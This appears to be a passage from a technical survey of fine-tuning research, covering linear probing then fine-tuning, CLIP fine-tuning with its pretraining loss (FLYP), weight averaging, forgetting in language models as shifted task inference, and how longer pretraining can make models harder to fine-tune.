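Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tested the two-step method on RoBERTa, a transformer language model, with a new head for classifying text. They report that it beat ordinary fine-tuning both ID and OOD, and that the features changed less, as in the image experiments. They also identify a second reason for the smaller change, which is that a probed head is much larger as well as pointing in a better direction. On one small dataset, probing raised the head's norm, a measure of the overall size of its weights, from 0.95 to 24.8, while full fine-tuning left it at 0.96. A large head turns a slight change in the features into a big change in the output, so the features need to change less to fit the data. When they artificially enlarged the head before fine-tuning, the features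 did change less.

The large head also tends to make the model overconfident. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence band was 64 points after the two steps and 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Temperature scaling reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points. This overconfidence may also explain some of the poor calibration that Trivedi and colleagues found. It is easy to correct if labelled data from the right distribution are available.

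Training the probe for too long can also limit what fine-tuning does. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) warns that if probing reaches 100% training accuracy, too little error remains for fine-tuning to change the features. In the worked example, which is an extreme case, the probed head leaves no error, so fine-tuning does nothing. This is ideal if the features are already perfect, but unhelpful if the task needs better ones. The paper's suggestions include a shorter probing stage and softened labels.

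The strongest theoretical objection to the two-step method is that probing first "only delays feature distortion" when a task needs a feature the pretrained network lacks (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026). *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* studies a small nonlinear network that has learned all but one of the features it needs. Probing cannot add the missing feature, so it sets the weights on the known features to wrong values that partly make up for the gap. Once fine-tuning begins to learn the new feature, those weights have to change again, and the known features change too.

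They confirmed this in a simulation with 20 known features, one missing feature, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 training examples. The two-step method did well for the first few passes through the data, but then its test error rose. By the end, its features were about as distorted as those from full fine-tuning. Training the inner layer much more slowly than the head kept the known features almost intact and still learned the new one, though it took longer. Penalizing changes to the inner weights also worked well.

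This reverses the ranking from Living-17, where probing first had beaten both training the head faster and adding a penalty. Differences between the settings could explain the reversal. A probe alone reached 96.5% ID accuracy on Living-17, so the pretrained network probably already had nearly everything the task required. Kumar and colleagues also stopped training when ID validation accuracy was best, which may have avoided the late deterioration. Boursier and Flammarion's theory used a difference in speed far larger than a factor of ten. Their simulation is a toy problem and does not show whether a real task needs a new feature.

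Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion for another simplified linear network in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. Whether a network can both reuse and refine its features depends on the relative scale of its layers at initialization, and a smaller scale in the earlier layers helps. They report that this relative scale also affects image networks and transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

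Applied results since 2025 are mixed. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) found that when many users each adapt a shared model to their own data, probing before fine-tuning gave the best balance between fitting a user's data and retaining what the shared model had learned. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025), by contrast, calls the two-step method "generally ineffective" for most fine-tuning of vision transformers with little labelled data. Those tests appear to measure accuracy on the new task, not on data shifted away from that task. They also use much smaller training sets than the original experiments, and changing every parameter to fit a few images is risky however the head is initialized.

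When labels are scarce, a plain probe can be the better choice. *FACT* (2026) uses the 2022 theory to justify probing when a developer can label only a few selected images, but acknowledges that the linear analysis is a simplification. The best layer to probe can depend on how far the data has shifted. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), researchers trained probes on every layer of a vision transformer. The final layer worked well on data close to the pretraining data, and intermediate layers became more useful as the data moved further away.

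## Fine-tuning image models with their pretraining loss

CLIP classifies images by comparing them with written class names, so a developer can fine-tune it with the same loss used in pretraining. In *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022), Goyal, Kumar and colleagues found that this approach, called FLYP, often worked better than methods designed specifically for fine-tuning. Four of the five authors worked at Carnegie Mellon, and Ananya Kumar worked at Stanford.

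### From captions to a classifier

CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g. Each turns its input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. The similarity of image i and caption j is

s_ij = f(I_i) · g(T_j) / τ

where τ is a scaling constant. Pretraining uses batches of B images paired with captions from the web. The *contrastive loss* for image i is

−log [exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)]

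This is low when an image matches its own caption much better than it matches the other captions in the batch. If the similarity is 5 for the right caption and 3 for each of two others, the right caption gets a probability of 79% and the loss is 0.24. The second half of the loss compares each caption with all the images.

To classify a new image, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one most similar to the image. The caption embeddings serve as the head. Used *zero-shot*, meaning with no training on the task, the smaller CLIP model that Goyal and colleagues mainly studied reaches 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

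FLYP fine-tunes the model as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Turn each label into a caption, using a template chosen at random from a list.
3. Compute the contrastive loss on these pairs and update both encoders.
4. After training, classify images with captions as before.

Standard fine-tuning drops the text encoder and gives each class its own vector of weights in the head. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, compares every image with all the classes. In FLYP, the text encoder still produces the class vectors, so related class names start with related vectors and change together. FLYP compares each image only with the captions in its batch, and an ImageNet batch of 512 contains about 400 of the 1,000 classes.

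### Results

The researchers compared FLYP with linear probing, standard fine-tuning, linear probing followed by fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with a penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values. All methods used AdamW, and the researchers chose settings without using OOD data. The table gives ID and OOD scores. The ImageNet OOD score is the average accuracy on five related test sets. Wildlife scores are macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones, and the satellite OOD score is accuracy in the worst region.

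| Method | ImageNet | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 / 58.7 | 8.7 / 11.0 | 20.4 / 18.7 |
| Linear probing | 79.9 / 57.2 | 44.5 / 31.1 | 48.2 / 30.5 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.4 / 54.8 | 48.1 / 35.0 | 68.5 / 39.2 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 81.8 / 60.5 | 49.7 / 34.7 | 68.4 / 40.4 |
| FLYP | 82.6 / 60.2 | 52.2 / 35.6 | 68.6 / 41.3 |

Standard fine-tuning started with a head built from CLIP's caption embeddings, so a randomly initialized head was not the reason OOD accuracy on ImageNet fell below the original model's. FLYP avoided this drop on average, but not on every test set. On drawings and other renditions, FLYP lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 71.4%, while standard fine-tuning lowered it to 66.1%.

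FLYP beat standard fine-tuning by 4.2 points over all seven OOD test sets but tied with the two-step method, at about 54%. It beat the two-step method in ID accuracy by 1.2 points on average.

FLYP also did well with very few labelled images. In one task, the model sees a picture of a sentence from a film review and decides whether the review is positive. With 32 labelled images per class, FLYP reached 68.0% accuracy and the two-step method 63.6%. With four per class, all the methods scored about 61%, barely above the original model's 60.5%.

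### Tests of why it works

Goyal and colleagues suspect that FLYP works because it matches pretraining exactly. They changed one part at a time:

- Using cross-entropy while still updating both encoders lowered the wildlife scores by 2 points ID and 0.6 OOD, and did much worse on ImageNet.
- Freezing the text encoder lowered the wildlife scores by 2.5 and 1.3 points.
- Adding cross-entropy to the contrastive loss lowered them by 2.6 and 0.5 points. On satellite images, it raised ID accuracy by 0.5 points and lowered OOD accuracy by 1.3.
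- Using one caption template instead of 80 made no difference on ImageNet.
- Halving the batch size lowered OOD accuracy by about 1 point on ImageNet and 0.5 on satellite images.

When a batch contains several images of the same class, such as dogs, the loss treats the caption of one as a wrong answer for the others. The researchers also tried removing the terms that do this, but accuracy fell by 1.3% on a tumour dataset with two classes. They took this as evidence that fine-tuning should match pretraining even where the loss looks flawed.

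The algebra suggests a simpler explanation. The tumour task used one caption per class. If the batch contains n_k images of class k, the loss for an image of class c is

−log [exp(s_c) / Σ_k n_k exp(s_k)] = −log [n_c exp(s_c) / Σ_k n_k exp(s_k)] + log n_c

The last term is constant, so it has no effect on training. The rest is cross-entropy with each class weighted by its frequency in the batch, so the repeated captions do not push an image away from its own class. Removing the repeated captions of an image's own class does more harm, because in a batch with 128 images of each class, the wrong class would then count 128 times and the right one only once. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for matching pretraining exactly.

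Developers still handle repeats in different ways. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides the target equally among all matching pairs, which is equivalent to FLYP's loss when each class has only one caption. *Learning from Failures* (2026) merges datasets with few classes to make repeats rarer.

The comparison with cross-entropy is better evidence that the loss matters, but it does not show why, because FLYP differs from the cross-entropy version both in comparing captions with images and in using only the classes in the batch. In her slides, Raghunathan presents FLYP as a way to reduce feature distortion. The 2022 paper did not measure how far the features moved and leaves the explanation as an open challenge.

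### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Another remedy leaves the training unchanged. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP in the standard way, then averaged each weight with its original value:

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

Here θ₀ is the original weights, θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights, and α is between 0 and 1. The researchers, mainly at the University of Washington, recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. With a large CLIP model, fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered average OOD accuracy from 73.4% to 68.6%. The equal mixture reached 86.8% and 76.9%, better than both models on both measures, and takes no more compute to run than one model.

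Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points typically produces a useless network. Here the fine-tuned model started from the original, and accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues observed this but did not explain the shape of the loss along that line.

They have a partial explanation for a simpler case, in which fine-tuning changes only the head. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The original model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the averaged output tended to follow whichever model was more accurate.

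Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but OOD accuracies as much as 8 points apart. A developer without OOD labels would not notice this gap. Averaging removed most of the harm from the higher rate.

The gains from FLYP and averaging partly add up. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, averaging raised OOD accuracy on the ImageNet test sets from 54.8% to 61.3% for standard fine-tuning, from 60.5% to 61.8% for the two-step method and from 60.2% to 63.2% for FLYP. If the two gains had added up fully, the combination would have reached 66.7%, so the two remedies probably protect some of the same abilities.

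In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the original representation averaging restores. They used a similarity score that equals 1 when two models arrange images in the same way. After standard fine-tuning, similarity to the original model was 0.40, and averaging the weights raised it to 0.83. They also trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks an embedding down into recognisable features such as "ladder" or "red paint". After fine-tuning, 19% of the original features remained, compared with 43% after averaging.

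Averaging is less useful when the original model is poor at the task. Wortsman and colleagues reported that an equal mixture improved OOD results on wildlife images by 6.2 points with the large CLIP model. With the smaller model, Morelli and colleagues reported OOD scores of 35.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, 33.1 for the best mixture and 30.8 for the equal mixture.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments suggest that the first comparison overstated FLYP's advantage over standard fine-tuning. In that comparison, FLYP led by 5.2 points on four of the ImageNet test sets. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) report almost the same accuracy for FLYP but much higher accuracy for standard fine-tuning, which reduces the gap to 1.5 points (60.6% to 59.1%). Different training settings could explain the discrepancy, given how much the learning rate matters.

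How FLYP compares with the two-step method depends on the model. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports average out-of-distribution accuracies of 59.5% for FLYP and 59.9% for the two-step method on the smaller CLIP model. On a larger one, FLYP averaged 71.4% and the two-step method 64.1%.

FLYP also does not reliably preserve CLIP's accuracy on other tasks. Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested zero-shot classification on ten other datasets, including cars, flowers and aircraft. Average accuracy fell from 66.0% to 49.5% with FLYP, 51.0% with the two-step method and 35.7% with standard fine-tuning. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), by contrast, reports that FLYP raised average accuracy on a different collection of datasets from 64.9% to 69.9%.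 The choice of datasets may explain some of this disagreement, but probably not all of it.

Matching the loss does not prevent a model from learning shortcuts either. Kim and colleagues tested a FLYP model on land birds and water birds shown against different backgrounds. It did worse than the original CLIP on birds with mismatched backgrounds, such as land birds over water. Their method, StarFT, adds phrases such as "in the desert" to the captions and keeps the model's responses to these phrases close to those of the original.

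Asadollahzadeh and colleagues offer a theory of what contrastive fine-tuning overwrites. They treat the image encoder as a matrix W and keep the text encoder frozen. Starting from pretrained weights W₀, training ends at

W = W₀(I − P) + W⋆

where P projects onto the directions that the fine-tuning images cover, and W⋆ is the smallest solution to the new task. The pretrained weights survive in the uncovered directions, but the new solution completely replaces them in the others. This resembles the linear account of feature distortion, and the contrastive loss gives no special protection. The theory does not cover full FLYP, in which the text encoder also changes.

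In the same model, penalising changes to the embeddings of the training images leaves a mixture of old and new in the covered directions:

WP = [λ/(1 + λ)] W₀P + [1/(1 + λ)] W⋆

With a penalty strength of λ = 1, half of the result comes from each. Several recent methods use a version of this idea:

- Morelli and colleagues use ordinary cross-entropy and add a penalty on the squared change in each image's embedding. Their main method, SAE-FT, instead penalises features that the sparse autoencoder did not find in the original embedding.
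- Suzuki and colleagues keep FLYP's loss but require the embeddings of a separate set of images and captions to move together, which preserves their relative positions. The method is called DiVE.
- TRACER compares the model during training with a running average of its own past weights, including the original ones.

The table gives percentage accuracy for the smaller CLIP model on ImageNet and its average on the same four shifted test sets.

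| Method | ImageNet | OOD | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | Kim and colleagues |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | Kim and colleagues |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | Kim and colleagues |
| Standard fine-tuning with averaging | 81.7 | 64.4 | Morelli and colleagues |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | Kim and colleagues |
| Squared penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | Morelli and colleagues |
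| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | Morelli and colleagues |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 64.7 | Suzuki and colleagues |
| TRACER | 82.8 | 65.5 | Asadollahzadeh and colleagues |

The squared penalty result is the most informative for FLYP because it shows that the pretraining loss is not necessary for robustness. Training with the penalty uses cross-entropy and no text encoder, yet it beats FLYP by almost 4 points OOD and slightly exceeds it on ImageNet. Limiting the change in the embeddings appears to matter more than the pretraining loss. The details of the penalty also matter, since a fixed-anchor version tested by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues reached only 59.6%.

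A penalty can also limit the model's performance when the original features are poor. On wildlife images, the squared penalty scored 34.7 out of distribution, below FLYP's 36.6. SAE-FT, which lets the model freely change the strength of existing features, scored 38.1, but with a margin of error of 1.6 points.

TRACER's larger advantage is in calibration. Its average calibration error on shifted images was 7.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the two-step method and 18.4 for FLYP.

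*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies weight averaging to language models fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning. Early checkpoints produce more varied solutions, while later ones are more often right on the first attempt. Averaging their weights gives a model with both strengths.

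## Forgetting in fine-tuned language models as a change in task inference

Averaging CLIP's original and fine-tuned weights restores part of what fine-tuning removed, but it requires the original weights. If a fine-tuned language model still has its old abilities but has stopped using them, a different prompt might be enough to bring them back. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon tested this idea in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). They hypothesise that a language model first infers which task a prompt poses and then performs it. Fine-tuning shifts the inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data, and this shift explains more of the forgetting than any loss of abilities does.

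The two steps correspond to two factors in an equation that Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, use to test the hypothesis. With θ for the task, and a sum in place of their integral,

P(y | prompt) = Σ_θ P(y | θ, prompt) · P(θ | prompt)

If the prompt is "hot, cold; tall, short; fast," then the task θ might be "give the opposite". The first factor is how well the model performs this task, and the second is the probability it assigns to the task. A change in either factor can cause the model to fail.

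### An experiment with regression tasks

Kotha and colleagues first studied small transformers trained on linear regression. Each prompt contains several pairs of x and y, related by y = w·x plus noise, and ends with a new x for which the model must predict y. The weights w define the task. During pretraining, w came from a fixed set of tasks in a share α of the prompts and from a Gaussian distribution in the rest, so almost every one of those remaining prompts had a new task. Fine-tuning then used only the fixed set.

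The best possible predictor for such a mixture combines two estimates:

ŵ = g ŵ_fixed + (1 − g) ŵ_new

ŵ_fixed is an average of the fixed tasks, weighted by how well each fits the examples. ŵ_new comes from ridge regression, (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y hold the examples and σ² is the noise variance. The probability that the prompt belongs to the fixed set is

g = α p_fixed / [α p_fixed + (1 − α) p_new]

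where p_fixed and p_new measure how likely the examples are under each source. If fine-tuning only raises α, it changes g and leaves the regression formula alone.

A small example shows which prompts fine-tuning harms most. Suppose the fixed set contains one task, w = 1, new tasks have weights with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. Each prompt contains one example, with x = 1. Fine-tuning raises α from 0.1 to 0.99.

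| y in the example | Ridge regression alone | Estimate of w before fine-tuning | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The estimate changes most in the middle row. That prompt is similar enough to the fixed task for the fine-tuned model to treat it as that task, but the two still differ enough for this to shift the estimate. The last prompt is so unlike the fixed task that even α = 0.99 has no visible effect. Kotha and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained transformers. Among prompts that posed new tasks, error rose most on those that most resembled the fine-tuning data.

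This suggests a way to recover the lost ability. If we double y to 5 in the middle row, the fine-tuned model estimates 4.00, and halving that gives 2.00, the regression answer. Kotha and colleagues call this method *conjugate prompting*. They change the prompt to look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same ability, then reverse the change in the answer. The method also recovered some of the lost performance in their transformers.

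However, a trained transformer does not always follow the optimal formula. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) found that transformers trained on a large enough fixed set of tasks did much better on new tasks than the optimal predictor for that set. The threshold was between about 16,000 and 33,000 tasks. When fine-tuning uses only the fixed set, nothing in the data rewards the model for keeping its regression ability, so long training could still gradually erase it.

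### In-context learning before and after instruction tuning

*In-context learning* means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. To test it in real language models, Kotha and colleagues wrote prompts that a model could treat either as a pattern to continue or as an instruction to follow. Instruction-tuned models continued the pattern less often than the models they came from. Because most instruction-tuning data is in English, the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, which recovered some of the lost in-context learning. Translation also recovered some of the reasoning ability that models lost when fine-tuned on code. The researchers also report that safety training suppresses a model's ability to produce harmful content without removing it.

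Translating the prompt adds no information about the task and usually makes the task harder, so a gain from translation would be hard to explain if fine-tuning had erased the ability.

Jiang and colleagues measured forgetting on a wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned each of four chat models on a sequence of further instruction tasks, either classification or text generation. They tested the models on four other tasks, including HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. The table gives average scores out of 100, first with no examples in the prompt and then with five.

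| Model | No examples: before | After classification | After generation | Five examples: before | After classification | After generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.2 | 37.7 | 38.9 | 46.6 | 27.0 | 37.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.2 | 43.5 | 36.0 | 52.9 | 48.0 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.7 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 56.3 | 47.7 | 40.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.9 | 40.1 | 35.7 | 54.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |

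The score with examples fell by more than the score without them in every case, including a third sequence that mixed the two kinds of task. After the classification tasks, Llama 2 7B's HellaSwag score fell from 59.0 to 24.2 with five examples, but only from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples. The model could evidently still do much of the task, but the examples now made it perform worse.

Jiang and colleagues used *function vectors* to separate the two factors in the equation. A transformer has many attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text. The researchers identified the ten heads that matter most for in-context learning, averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, and added the averages to get a vector that acts as a signal for that task. Adding the original model's HellaSwag vector to the fine-tuned model's internal state raised the HellaSwag score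 by an average of 7.3 points in one set of runs. In another case, subtracting the vector for the most recently trained task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1.

These interventions supply the right task, or remove a wrong one, without retraining the model. The gains support the hypothesis but are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tried five layers and reported the best. The interventions also restored only part of what the models had lost.

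### When models stop relying on the supplied text

When a prompt includes a passage and a question about it, a model can answer from the passage or from what it learned in pretraining. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that reliance on the passage first rises during instruction tuning and then falls, though instruction tuning might be expected to favour the passage. The four Carnegie Mellon researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on three common instruction datasets and tested checkpoints during training.

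In their tests, the prompt conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. One test uses biographies of 500 real people with some facts changed, and another has 400 questions about invented world events. A third asks for an unusual ending to a famous quotation, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". The score is the share of answers that follow the prompt.

When Llama 2 was fine-tuned on the TULU dataset, this share rose from about 40% to almost 90% on the invented events, then gradually declined. On the quotations, it rose from 40% to 70% before falling. Across the tests, it rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. Meanwhile, average performance on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading kept improving, so a developer watching only those scores would have missed the fall. The share often peaked well before the end of the first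 pass through the data, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely cause.

The researchers ruled out two simple explanations in experiments on Alpaca, another of the datasets:

- The model might be memorising new facts that contradict the test passages. They removed every training example that mentioned a country or capital, about 5% of the data, and tested the model on false claims about capitals. Reliance on the passage still fell.
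- Too few training examples might include a passage. They kept only the 30% or so that did, and reliance still fell.

The fall in reliance on the passage depended on whether the model needed the passage to answer. A model that already knows Lionel Messi's nationality can state it without reading an account of his career, but it can't rank players by a table of scores without the table. Goyal and colleagues measured the perplexity of each correct answer with the passage removed, and dropped the quarter of examples for which it was lowest. After fine-tuning on the rest, the model's reliance on the passage barely fell. The same filter also prevented the fall on SQuAD, a reading test whose passages always contain the answer word for word.

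The rise and fall follow from how cross-entropy loss weights examples. Each example pushes up the score of its correct answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose p starts at 5% when the passage is essential and 60% when it is redundant. The pushes are then 0.95 and 0.40, and the model learns to use the passage. Once the probabilities reach 95% and 80%, the pushes are 0.05 and 0.20, so the redundant examples dominate. Stored knowledge predicts the answers to these examples better than the passage does, so training shifts the model's attention back towards that knowledge. Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs over the first two training steps of a simplified transformer with one layer and one attention head.

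Their remedies had limited success. Adding passages with altered facts, equal to 10% of Alpaca, helped on the biographies but not on the quotations, and accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Training only the weights that direct attention helped on the invented events but not on the other two tests.

Later experiments confirm that the training mix controls this balance. Lee, Yoon and colleagues report in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that training with passages makes models depend more on supplied text and less on stored knowledge. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models trained with more context did better when the test context was helpful but generally worse when it was missing or wrong.

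Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that instruction-tuned models rely less on the context when the prompt uses the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. This fits the task-inference account well, since a passage with a question can pose either a reading task or a recall task. The markers make the prompt look like the fine-tuning data without adding any information about the passage.

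In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of three newer pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. When the prompt stated a false fact in one short sentence, the base models followed it 65% to 87% of the time and the tuned models 22% to 37%. When a longer, coherent passage made the same false claim, the tuned models followed it 88% to 99% of the time. Largely the same attention heads controlled whether a model followed the claim before and after tuning, so the tuned models could still use the context. Users may also want a model to reject a bare false statement, in which case the change is not a defect.

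### Is the old ability intact?

Success with an altered prompt shows that some of the ability survived, but fine-tuning may still have damaged it. A translated prompt may rely on parts of the network that fine-tuning hardly changed, while the parts that handle English have deteriorated. One would also expect partial recovery if fine-tuning had both shifted the model's task inference and weakened the ability.

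Theory shows that fine-tuning can erase a model's ability to learn from examples. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified attention model that learns regression tasks from examples. They fine-tuned it to solve one task without examples. In the optimal fine-tuned model, the weights that compare a new input with earlier ones are zero. Given unlimited examples, the fine-tuned model's error rises to that of a model that always predicts zero. This happens even on the task it was fine-tuned for, so a wrong guess about the task cannot explain the failure. Freezing the weights that compare inputs preserved most of the ability to learn from examples, both in theory and in a test on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

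A stricter test of recovery measures knowledge that the recovery procedure could not have supplied. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Next, they briefly retrained the model on half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100% when the retraining started from the model at step 150, and 96% when it started from the model at the end of training on the new people. The retraining could not have taught the model these answers, so most of the facts had survived, though a few probably had not.

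Palit, Draye and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model could recover forgotten facts without retraining on them (*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, 2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, on facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. When the new facts concerned real products, recall never recovered by itself. The researchers then removed the largest direction of change from each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts in both cases. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

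They attribute the collapse to a shift that all the old facts share. Early in fine-tuning, the internal representations of old and new facts move together towards the kinds of answer in the new data. This shift hides the old facts but preserves the differences between them. Smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate more slowly and cause the permanent loss.

The length of fine-tuning affects what a model forgets. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the other rules. They could still interpret such text, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

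The two kinds of loss also respond differently to the learning rate. The time until a model stops using a rule is inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until it can no longer interpret the rule is inversely proportional to the square of the rate. Luo and colleagues attribute the second, slower loss to random noise in the training steps, which gradually moves the parameters away from their pretrained values. Penalizing that movement delayed or prevented this loss.

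The researchers found a similar sequence in a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that. Until the representation deteriorated, a little French training brought the language back immediately, but relearning was much harder afterwards. In larger models trained to write code, they saw the two timescales only in limited cases.

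Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, give a more reassuring picture of ordinary training by developers. They compared answers to individual questions before and after training in nearly 30 combinations of model and method, and subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. But when a model stops answering a question correctly, this measure cannot show whether the model has lost the fact or is failing to retrieve it.

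## How longer pretraining can make a language model harder to fine-tune

How much a model forgets in fine-tuning also depends on how long it was pretrained. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Harvard and Princeton found that the same change to a model's parameters does more damage after longer pretraining, an effect they call *progressive sensitivity*. If the damage grows faster than the base model improves, extra pretraining makes the fine-tuned model worse, which they call *catastrophic overtraining*. The declines in public models were smaller than that name suggests, at two or three percentage points.

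### Why developers train small models for so long

With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model on less text or a small model on more. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) put the best balance at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or 140 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters. Developers now use far more. Springer and colleagues give the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter.

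The 20-token rule doesn't count the computation needed to use the model. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and each token it processes afterwards takes about 2N. A model half the size therefore needs half as much computation per token, and with enough use, this saving can exceed the computation added by much longer training.

The case for small models is stronger when users sample many answers to the same question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, compare models given the same amount of compute for producing answers. One answer from a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as ten of the same length from a 7-billion-parameter model. If the smaller model solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about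 89%. This is useful only if someone can recognise the right answer. Using 106 models with up to 901 million parameters, the researchers calculated that, under such a compute limit, it is best to train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

### Fine-tuning the checkpoints of public models

OLMo-1B is an open language model with about a billion parameters, and its developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned six of these checkpoints, which had been pretrained on between 41 billion and 3.1 trillion tokens. Their main dataset was Anthropic-HH, which has 180,000 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They fine-tuned on the preferred answers.

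The researchers measured performance on the new task with AlpacaEval, in which a larger language model compares two models' answers to the same instructions. They compared each model with another fine-tuned OLMo-1B, because the judge would have preferred GPT-4's answers nearly every time. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates, kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score and averaged three runs.

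The base model kept improving up to the last checkpoint. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. Scores also fell on HellaSwag and on PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning. Overall, the fine-tuned model dropped back to about the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. Performance also declined with TULU, another instruction dataset. The AlpacaEval result is more surprising because it measures the skill that fine-tuning was meant to teach, not an older ability.

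The researchers also turned the checkpoints into models that answer questions about images. They used LLaVA, a procedure that first trains a small adapter between a vision model and the language model, then fine-tunes the language model as well. Longer pretraining kept raising the average score on five image tests, but it eventually lowered the fine-tuned model's score on PIQA. It also widened the gap between the base model and the fine-tuned one on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

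This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of tests. Springer and colleagues place the start of the decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, but they tested nothing between 2.35 and 3.1 trillion, so their estimate depends on a single late checkpoint. They repeated the fine-tuning three times, which measures the randomness of fine-tuning but can't show whether this checkpoint happened to be a poor starting point or whether a second pretraining run would have had the same decline.

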